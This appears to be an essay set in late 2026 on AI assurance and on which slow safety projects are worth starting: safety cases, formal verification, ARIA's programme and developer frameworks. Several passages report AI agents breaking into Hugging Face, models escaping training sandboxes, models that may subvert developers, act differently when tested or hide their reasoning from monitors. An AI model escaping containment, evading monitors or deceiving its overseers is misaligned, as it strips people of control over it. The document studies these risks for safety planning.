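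Hugging Face's survival is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because it depended a good deal on the agents' goal, which was to pass a test. By OpenAI's account, many already had the answer they needed and kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how the test was scored. Seven hundred agents trying to destroy data or spread to other companies would have tested Hugging Face's defences much more severely. Cotra, who helped to investigate, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. She could be right even if progress stays gradual, because agents only somewhat better at hiding might not set off an alarm.

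## Whether assurance can be had before it is needed

OpenAI took weeks to understand its most serious failures of 2026, so good evidence about the models before they could act would have been very valuable. Developers can get this evidence by testing a model, building a safety case, or formally proving that a system meets a precise requirement. Proofs provide the strongest assurance and tests the weakest, but stronger assurance takes longer to obtain and is possible for fewer systems.

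### Tests, safety cases and proofs

A developer can run thousands of tests within days. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar cases. Reaching the same confidence for a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues found the second assumption increasingly doubtful.

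A safety case combines test results with other evidence in an argument that others can check. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments, thinks a case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe from training or deploying a system. It expects a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which is currently working at OpenAI, will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. The claims depend on each other. For example, a lack of known attempts means little unless monitors would have noticed one. Six people have four months for this assessment, which covers only part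 of what a full safety case would need.

The argument in a safety case may also be wrong. Suppose a case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious mistake and that the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Reducing the stated figure would barely change the overall risk, whereas halving the chance of a serious mistake would nearly halve it.

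Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. It can work well for small, critical pieces of software. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a programme run by the American agency DARPA in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort a proof takes has tended to grow steeply with the size of the system. A proof also assumes that people have described both the system and the requirement correctly.

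### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a three-part approach to extending such guarantees to AI. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings work and respond to its actions. A safety specification is a property the AI should satisfy. A verifier checks that the AI satisfies the specification within the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee.

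For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe demand, generators and power lines. The specification might require that the AI raise the annual chance of a major blackout by no more than one in a million, compared with doing nothing. The verifier can't test every situation the world model allows, so it needs evidence that covers them all.

One kind of evidence is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system. If the number always falls, the system has to settle down. Suppose the controller halves any deviation from the grid's normal frequency each second. The square of the deviation is then a Lyapunov function. It falls to a quarter of its previous value each second, so the deviation can't grow. Finding such a function for a complicated system may be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann therefore wants AI to do the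 search and a small, trusted program to do the check, so that nobody has to trust the AI's work.

The guarantee applies to the real grid only if the world model is accurate enough. If the model leaves out a delay, the real controller might overcorrect, causing a deviation to grow by 10% every second. After 24 seconds it would be about ten times as large, even though the proof contained no mistake.

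### Objections and replies

This dependence on the world model is a serious problem. Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observations, memory or the modelled dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

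A planner can make small errors worse by searching for the best plan. If an AI considers 10,000 plans and its world model wrongly rates 0.1% of them as safe, ten unsafe plans will pass. If those ten also appear to achieve the most, the AI will choose one of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model needs only the detail that matters for the specification, and that where people are unsure, it can allow for a wider range of outcomes than they expect. For example, engineers could model the wind as taking any speed from calm to storm instead of trying to predict it. The guarantee would then hold at any of those speeds, but the controller might keep expensive reserves running for storms that never come.

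*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents could learn world models whose errors people can measure. If a proof showed that the risk within the model was at most 0.1%, and the model's errors could add at most 0.4%, the real risk would be at most 0.5%. This would be a considerable improvement, but an error measured in familiar situations may not apply in new ones, and a capable AI could create new ones. Ammann suggests adding a monitor that compares the world model with what is actually happening, and a backup controller that can take over.

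The specification is just as difficult. Engineers can set limits on a grid's voltage and frequency, but nobody knows how to write down everything that people would count as unacceptable harm from a general-purpose assistant. The specification would have to define manipulation precisely, for instance, and the world model would have to predict how people react to what the assistant writes. Ammann's programme is funding research on how to elicit and audit specifications, and on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. This research is a sensible response to the objection but has not yet resolved it.

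The replies seem good enough for grids and firewalls, where engineers can define the harm and usually have a safe state to fall back on. They are much weaker for the general-purpose systems that worry MIRI.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the proposal into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies safety first.

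In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and he now thought ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

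By May 2026 the programme had also changed its aim. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on societal resilience. It is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet.

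Faster AI progress had therefore made the technical part of the plan easier, while the political part had become less realistic. The programme still uses assurance methods, but mainly to strengthen society's defences rather than to decide which AI systems people may deploy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, that danger could arrive before the programme's planned end in late 2027.

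### What cheaper proofs would change

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs. The release suggests that proving is getting easier, which would make the verifier the easiest of the three parts to supply. But someone who wants safe software must first write the statement to be proved, which a mathematician looking for a proof already has.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the AI could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most people would notice this mistake at once, but a similar gap in a specification of harmless behaviour could be much harder to see.

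Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A proof doesn't help, though, if the specification is wrong. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, safety will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still need to check carefully.

AI may speed up that work too, by looking for programs that satisfy a specification but that people would reject, such as the one that returns an empty list. This should work well where people can recognise a bad result, but less well for the parts of alignment where, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, human judgement is systematically wrong.

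Proofs could probably help sooner with sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers train and test models. Engineers can specify that a sandbox may send messages only to a short list of addresses, then prove that the software enforces this rule. The proof would still hold for a stronger model, but it would cover only the escape routes in the specification. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends attacking every service a model could reach during training, including a store of saved web pages. A proof about the sandbox software might also have missed the configuration error that allowed September's escape.

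### Why the deadline has moved

Until recently, companies' safety policies mostly required safeguards by the time of release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required them before deployment for models with "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. It required safeguards during development as well only for models with "Critical" capability, which could create entirely new ways of causing such harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still applied mainly to models in external use, and covered internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

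Release is a reasonable deadline if the main danger is that customers will misuse a model. Other dangers begin earlier.

| Danger | When it can begin |
|---|---|
| The model breaks out of its sandbox | When training first lets it use tools or run code |
| Somebody steals the model's weights | As soon as training has produced useful weights |
| The model sabotages research or its successors | When staff start to use it internally |
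| Customers misuse the model | At release |

A review before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved.

The earlier deadline also reduces the available evidence. If a company trains a model for three months and then uses it internally for two, a safety case due at release can draw on five months of observations. If the case is due before training, the developer has to argue instead from earlier models, smaller training runs and the strength of its sandboxes.

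OpenAI did this while its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks) was on hold in August 2026. Help Net Security reports that the company used smaller runs to learn how the models behaved and gather more evidence of alignment. This approach relies on the large run resembling the small ones, much as Google DeepMind's plan relies on continuity, so it would fail if a new ability appeared only at the larger scale. A developer can reduce that risk by pausing a long run several times to examine the partly trained model, but each pause lengthens the run.

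### What developers now offer

On 28 September 2026, eight days after another of its models had escaped during training, OpenAI proposed a standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as AI improves, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

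The documentation would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the sandbox contains it and how monitors watch it. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the review would work. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a serious alarm in time, training pauses automatically. If they discover a flaw that might invalidate the case, they have to begin pausing all affected runs.

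These rules should make it harder to carry on after a warning, as staff did in June. But the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, which loses money and time whenever it stops. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be far better than current practice.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. OpenAI relies heavily on containment and monitoring instead, and says frontier training should have no live internet access. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing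 power needed to run the models it covers.

GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning is part of a wider problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, accepts that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The company therefore proposes that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, they would have to show that they can still monitor their models reliably.

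OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. Companies could compare this number fairly easily, but it might not reflect a jump in a particular ability, just as the general capability index didn't reflect GPT-5.5's jump in skill at cyberattacks. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI also proposes other tests, which would probably matter more for specific dangers.

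In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release a model it judged too risky until it had adequate safeguards. It also promised to define each level of danger, with tests for warning signs, before its models reached the level below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by May 2025 the company had dropped part of the second promise. In February 2026 it also dropped its pledge to pause.

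In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks substantial when only a few months separate the leading American companies.

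In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. But he wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and letting regulators block either step. Such a law would bind companies much more firmly than a voluntary delay, since a company that has dropped one pledge could drop another. OpenAI also wants common standards, partly because its own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost".

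### More evidence in less time

A fast takeoff increases the need for assurance but makes it harder to obtain. In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, and ordinary tests can support that. For a stronger model, the developer has to argue that containment would hold. Once the model needs broad access to do useful work, the developer has to show that it wouldn't misuse that access, which is the hardest of these claims to support. In a fast takeoff, developers might need all three arguments within a year or two.

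Faster AI progress would also make the evidence in safety cases go out of date sooner. Suppose a safety case takes four months to prepare and review, and its evidence holds until the length of cyber task that AI can complete has doubled. At the doubling time of 8 months that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, the finished case would hold for another four months. At the institute's later estimate of 4.7 months, it would hold for about three weeks. If the doubling time fell to three months, the evidence would be out of date a month before the review ended.

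METR's November report found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. At that rate, a developer that spends four months on a safety case falls behind by as much progress as would take nearly eight months without AI's help.

Developers could shift some of the balance back toward assurance by slowing capability research. Amodei said in September that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take nearly nine six-week delays.

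Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a company can use a new model to help build the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. If each model were needed to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 models a year, leaving as little as two weeks for each safety case. A 90-day wait would allow about four models a year, with three months for each case, which is a month less than Apollo's six researchers have for their four claims.

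## Which slow projects are still worth starting

A safety case takes months to prepare, but some protections take years, and very capable AI may arrive before they are ready. Ord lists kinds of work that pay off slowly, including founding a research field, completing a PhD and rising through a government department. He thinks quicker projects would achieve more than most of these over the next three years, but that slow ones can be worth far more if there is time to finish them.

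### A rule for slow projects

The value of starting a slow project depends on the chance that people finish it before they need it, what it is worth if it is only partly finished by then, what it is worth if they finish it late, and how far AI can shorten it. A short formula covers everything except the effect of AI. If a project would be worth V when finished in time, its expected value is

V × (p + (1 − p) × k)

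Here p is the chance that a project is finished in time, and k is the share of its value that people still get if it is left unfinished or completed late. Suppose a project would be worth 100 units if finished in time, and has a 40% chance of that. Its expected value is 40 units if an unfinished or late version is worthless, and 55 units if k is 25%.

If AI can shorten a project, the project is more likely to finish in time, but waiting to start it also becomes more attractive. The exception is steps that will stay slow whatever AI can do, and Cotra would begin with those.

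### The chance of finishing in time

Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, which Ord quotes, gives one set of values for p. He put the chance of expert-level AI arriving during the current US presidential term at 28%, so a project ready when the term ends in January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time. He gave the next term another 35%, so a project ready by January 2033 has a 37% chance. He gave the term after that 13%, so a project ready by January 2037 has a 24% chance.

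His group has since shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) puts the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. A project that will be ready at the end of 2027 therefore has a 35% to 65% chance of being ready before such AI arrives. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), by 27 November Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

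The table compares his March forecast with Ord's and with an illustration based on the November figures. The illustration assumes exactly a 50% chance before January 2029 and divides the rest among later periods in the same proportions as the March forecast. It probably overstates the case for slow projects, since the top of the group's range was already 65% a year earlier. Ord's column uses his median of 2038, his 10% chance within three years and his 20% chance within five, with rough estimates between those points. Ord is forecasting a slightly different milestone, AI that transforms the world.

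| Project ready by | Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Illustration from November 2026 | Ord, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 50% | about 90% |
| January 2033 | 37% | 26% | about 70% |
| January 2037 | 24% | 17% | about 55% |

Other people's forecasts remain closer to Ord's. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gave a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and his median for full automation is 2040.

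The November figures could also move again. They depend more on METR's report than on any other evidence, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying that the debate most urgently needs far more concrete evidence, and of better quality. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone starting a six-year project should expect the forecasts to change several times before it ends.

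For all these dates, the deadline is the arrival of very capable AI. That is reasonable for many plans, because Ord expects plans that come to fruition later to be seriously disrupted. But some dangers, such as a weaker model helping somebody make a pathogen, have an earlier deadline. A deliberate slowdown would postpone the deadline, but Lifland and colleagues assume that there won't be a substantial one.

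### How much better a slow project has to be

If a project is worthless until it is finished, the finished project has to be 1/p times as valuable as something that works immediately. For a project due in January 2033, that is about 1.4 times on Ord's forecast, 2.7 times on Kokotajlo's March forecast and nearly 4 times on the November illustration.

Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. With a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's March forecast it would keep only about half.

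Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their next best, so a discount of this size may not change their choice. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. That seems plausible with his dates, but much less so with Kokotajlo's. Ord also mentions another reason to favour quick work. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so direct work has extra value today, which can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

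Toby Ord supports slow work partly because of his own experience. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AGI might come too soon for the book to matter. There was enough time, and many people working on these risks have told him that it inspired them. His example shows that slow projects can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often they do, because people hear much less about projects that came too late.

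### Stockpiles, treaties and late arrivals

Some projects give protection in proportion to how much of them is finished. Half a stockpile of respirators, for example, protects about half as many people as a full one. But a treaty protects nobody until governments have agreed on all of it, because it has no force before then.

Suppose a stockpile and a treaty would each take from January 2027 to January 2033 to complete, and each would be worth 100 units when finished. The stockpile grows steadily. On average, people will have built about a sixth of it if AI arrives before January 2029, and about two-thirds if AI arrives in the four years after that.

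| Expected value | Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Illustration from November 2026 | Ord, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 65 | 50 | 85 |
| Treaty | 37 | 26 | 70 |

The difference between the stockpile and the treaty is larger once costs are counted. Under Kokotajlo's March forecast, people who spend steadily and stop when AI arrives will spend 65% of the budget on average. For the stockpile, this buys 65% of the protection, so each unit of money does as much good as it would if AI were certain to come late. For the treaty, it buys only a 37% chance of protection. Short timelines are therefore a weak argument against anything that people can buy piece by piece, provided each piece works as soon as it arrives and people could use the unspent money for something else.

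Such purchases come close to passing two tests that Mowshowitz proposes. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if AI takes longer. A government that buys respirators every month would have some protection by the end of 2027. If AI came in 2035 instead, the government would still have the respirators, though it would need to replace those that had expired.

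The value of finishing late depends on whether the danger can recur. If a biological attack is equally likely in each of the next ten years, a vaccine factory that opens after three years still protects people for seven of them. If the danger is a single unrecoverable takeover, a defence that arrives afterwards is useless. This favours biodefence over work on loss of control, since biodefence also helps against natural pandemics, which will continue whatever happens with AI.

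### How AI shortened a software project

AI has already greatly shortened some lead times. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using it to translate the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage much of the computer's memory. Memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes, and attackers often exploit similar mistakes in other software. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes before the software runs.

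Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. They could not have fixed bugs or security problems in the meantime, so he says they would never have done it. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The AI would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. His first attempt at the full set went wrong within two minutes because the copies of Claude were interfering with each other's work. After he changed their instructions, up to about 64 copies worked at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and Sumner told them to look for reasons the code was wrong.

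The translation depended on Bun's existing tests. Bun had about 60,000, which made more than a million checks, and its developers had written them in a different language from Bun itself. This meant Claude could run the same tests on the Rust version and keep correcting it until they all passed. Without them, Sumner would have had over a million lines of new code and no quick way to tell whether it worked.

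Even with the tests, the translation introduced 19 known errors, which the team later fixed. After Sumner accepted the new code, the team put it through 11 rounds of security review. Rust's compiler still can't guarantee that about 4% of the code uses memory safely. On 19 July, Willison found evidence that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was already running the new version on millions of devices, but Bun's developers had released it to the public only as a test version. By then the project had taken 11 weeks. If Sumner's estimate of a year includes the same checking, AI had sped up the path to a full release by less than a factor of five.

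Translating Bun was also unusually well suited to AI, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as fast overall. But developers can use AI to rewrite insecure software before it can replace programmers entirely. AI had already translated Bun when Halstead, in the same August update, gave full replacement only a 60% chance by January 2030.

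Rewriting 100 million lines of code would cost about $31 million at the Bun translation's cost per line, less than half of what the Institute for Progress wants the United States to spend on pathogen detection each year. Money and programmers may therefore no longer be the main obstacle for much important software. But a water company whose control software has few tests would struggle to tell whether a translation behaved correctly, and its engineers might have to try it on spare equipment before using it to run the pumps. Every company that uses the software would then have to install the new version.

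The slow work worth starting now is writing tests and arranging to install updates quickly. AI can help write the tests, but people who know the equipment have to confirm that the tests describe what the software should do. Developers can then reuse the tests with every better model.

### Factories, equipment and pathogen detection

AI can speed up much less of the work in manufacturing. Suppose a vaccine factory takes three years: six months to design, two years to build and equip, and six months to inspect and approve. If AI made the design work 33 times as fast, as in the Bun translation, it would take less than a week, but the factory would still take about two and a half years. AI might also speed up the building work, but the builders would still have to wait for machines, concrete and inspectors.

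The Covid pandemic shows how far apart the two kinds of lead time can be. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, which was unusually fast. But a year later, at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, partly because richer countries had bought most of the early supply. An AI that could design a vaccine in a day would have done very little to shorten that second year of waiting.

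Respirators are easier to obtain in time than vaccines. A government can order them from existing factories and store them as they arrive, and they work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Vaccines protect more completely, but most of the benefit of building a vaccine factory comes only once it opens. Governments could reduce the risk of it opening too late by paying existing factories to keep spare capacity ready, which would give some protection much sooner than a new factory.

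A pathogen detection network falls between these cases. Each airport or sewage works that starts taking samples adds some warning, and the busiest sites probably add the most, so half a network might provide well over half the benefit. AI can help analyse the samples, but people still have to install the sampling equipment and collect the samples. Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow so quickly. If infections double every four days, a network that detects an outbreak 12 days sooner finds it at an eighth of the size. In the terms used earlier, detection shortens repair time. It can't stop an outbreak by itself, so it is worth much more if equipment and vaccines are also available.

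### Verifying agreements about AI

Technology for verifying AI agreements could support assurance by showing that nobody was training a system without the required evidence of safety. It could also support resilience by helping countries stop development together after a serious incident.

Part of the lead time is spent thinking. Ord told Wiblin about a nuclear disarmament method in which one side sawed its bombers in half with a huge circular saw so that the other side's spy planes could see they were gone. He thinks people come up with such ideas only after considering a problem for a long time. The saw was simple, which is encouraging for AI because some verification methods may need little new equipment once somebody has thought of them, but very few people are working on the problem.

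Reaching agreement usually takes longer than developing the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the first START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1982. They signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and followed the same schedule, the treaty would take effect in 2039, after Ord's median date. Ord thinks a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible, and fear could make governments move much faster than they did in the 1980s. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about timelines, agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need such a treaty.

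A verification method can still be useful without a treaty, because governments could adopt it quickly if they later decided to act. But a method that relies on the details of today's chips could be obsolete by 2035. Researchers can reduce this risk by working on several methods and putting some effort into those that don't depend on a particular chip design.

Verification could also make a slowdown possible, which would give every other slow project more time. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats each project separately. In the November illustration, a project due in January 2031 has about a 38% chance of being ready in time. A two-year slowdown that began before the deadline would raise this to 50%. An agreement with a one-in-four chance of being ready in time could therefore be worth pursuing even for someone who mainly cared about vaccines or alignment research.

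### Alignment theory and new researchers

Foundational alignment theory is assurance work with the longest and least certain lead time of these projects. MIRI thinks it could take generations. Even a ten-year programme started in January 2027 would have only about a 17% chance of finishing in time on the November illustration, compared with about 55% on Ord's forecast. A theory with an important step missing might provide no assurance.

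AI could greatly shorten the work, because theory needs few experiments and no factories. But people would then have to judge whether the AI's theory was right, and Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in that kind of work to go unnoticed. The most useful early work may therefore be to state the problem precisely and say what a solution would have to show. Researchers could finish some of that in a year or two, and it would help people check AI's later work. They can more safely put off proving the main results, although starting on the proofs may show them that they have stated the problem badly.

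Building a research field can also take a long time to produce benefits. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field grows at a steady rate from one person to 300 in ten years, it has only about three people after two years. Most of the benefit comes at the end, so a project that depends on this kind of growth loses nearly all of it if AI arrives early.

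Training individual researchers can be quicker. A student who begins a PhD in 2027 might finish in 2033, and could produce some useful research before then. An experienced engineer might learn to do useful safety work in six months. A programme that trained 100 engineers every six months would have produced 400 by January 2029, when the PhD student would be a third of the way through. The new researchers could work on either assurance or resilience. During crunch time, some of the most valuable might be those who check research done by AI, because even light checking could take thousands of people.

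### Which projects survive short timelines

The table applies the formula to these cases, assuming that each project starts in January 2027 and that each term's probability is spread evenly over its four years. The lead times and values of k are also assumptions, chosen to show how the projects differ. The software row assumes that AI does most of the rewriting, and its k is lower than the stockpile's because attackers can choose targets that still run the old version.

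| Project | Kind of work | Lead time | Value kept if AI comes first (k) | Expected share of full value, November illustration | The same, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Resilience | 2 years | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Pathogen detection | Resilience | 2 years | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Rewriting insecure software | Resilience | 2 years | 25% | 63% | 93% |
| Vaccine factory | Resilience | 3 years | 25% | 58% | 89% |
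| New researchers with PhDs | Both | 6 years | 25% | 44% | 78% |
| Verification technology and an agreement to use it | Both | 6 years | 0% | 26% | 70% |
| Foundational alignment theory | Assurance | 10 years | 0% | 17% | 55% |

Protective equipment, pathogen detection and software rewriting keep the most value under short timelines. A vaccine factory keeps less, but still more than half. On these assumptions, resilience projects clearly do better, mainly because people can finish them sooner and get some benefit from parts of them. The ranking doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If an unfinished alignment theory kept 25% of its value instead of none, its expected share in the November illustration would rise from 17% to 38%, still well below the vaccine factory's.

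The percentages show how much of its value each project keeps, not how valuable it was to begin with. For alignment theory to be a better choice than a stockpile of protective equipment at the same cost, it would have to start out about 4.5 times as valuable on the November illustration, but only 1.7 times as valuable on Ord's forecast. MIRI would probably put the ratio far above 4.5, because respirators can't stop a superintelligence. Somebody mainly worried about engineered pandemics could reasonably say the opposite.

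This disagreement matters most if AI arrives soon. Forethought expects short timelines and a fast takeoff to go together, so the stockpile may be ready in time for a future in which misaligned AI is the main danger. The stockpile would not show whether the next model was safe to train, but it would still help against people who misuse weaker systems. It might also help a country survive while it shut down its own networks to stop an AI system, a step Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for.

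Assurance work with a short lead time is still worth starting even on the November dates. Developers can build tests for sabotage, strengthen sandboxes and retrain engineers within months, so the discount for slow projects hardly affects this work. A funder who takes both forecasts seriously could start all of it now, along with the stockpiles and detection networks, and pay for a smaller amount of theory and verification work in stages. Requiring each stage to produce something useful within a year or two would let the funder expand the work if AI took longer and lose less if it didn't.
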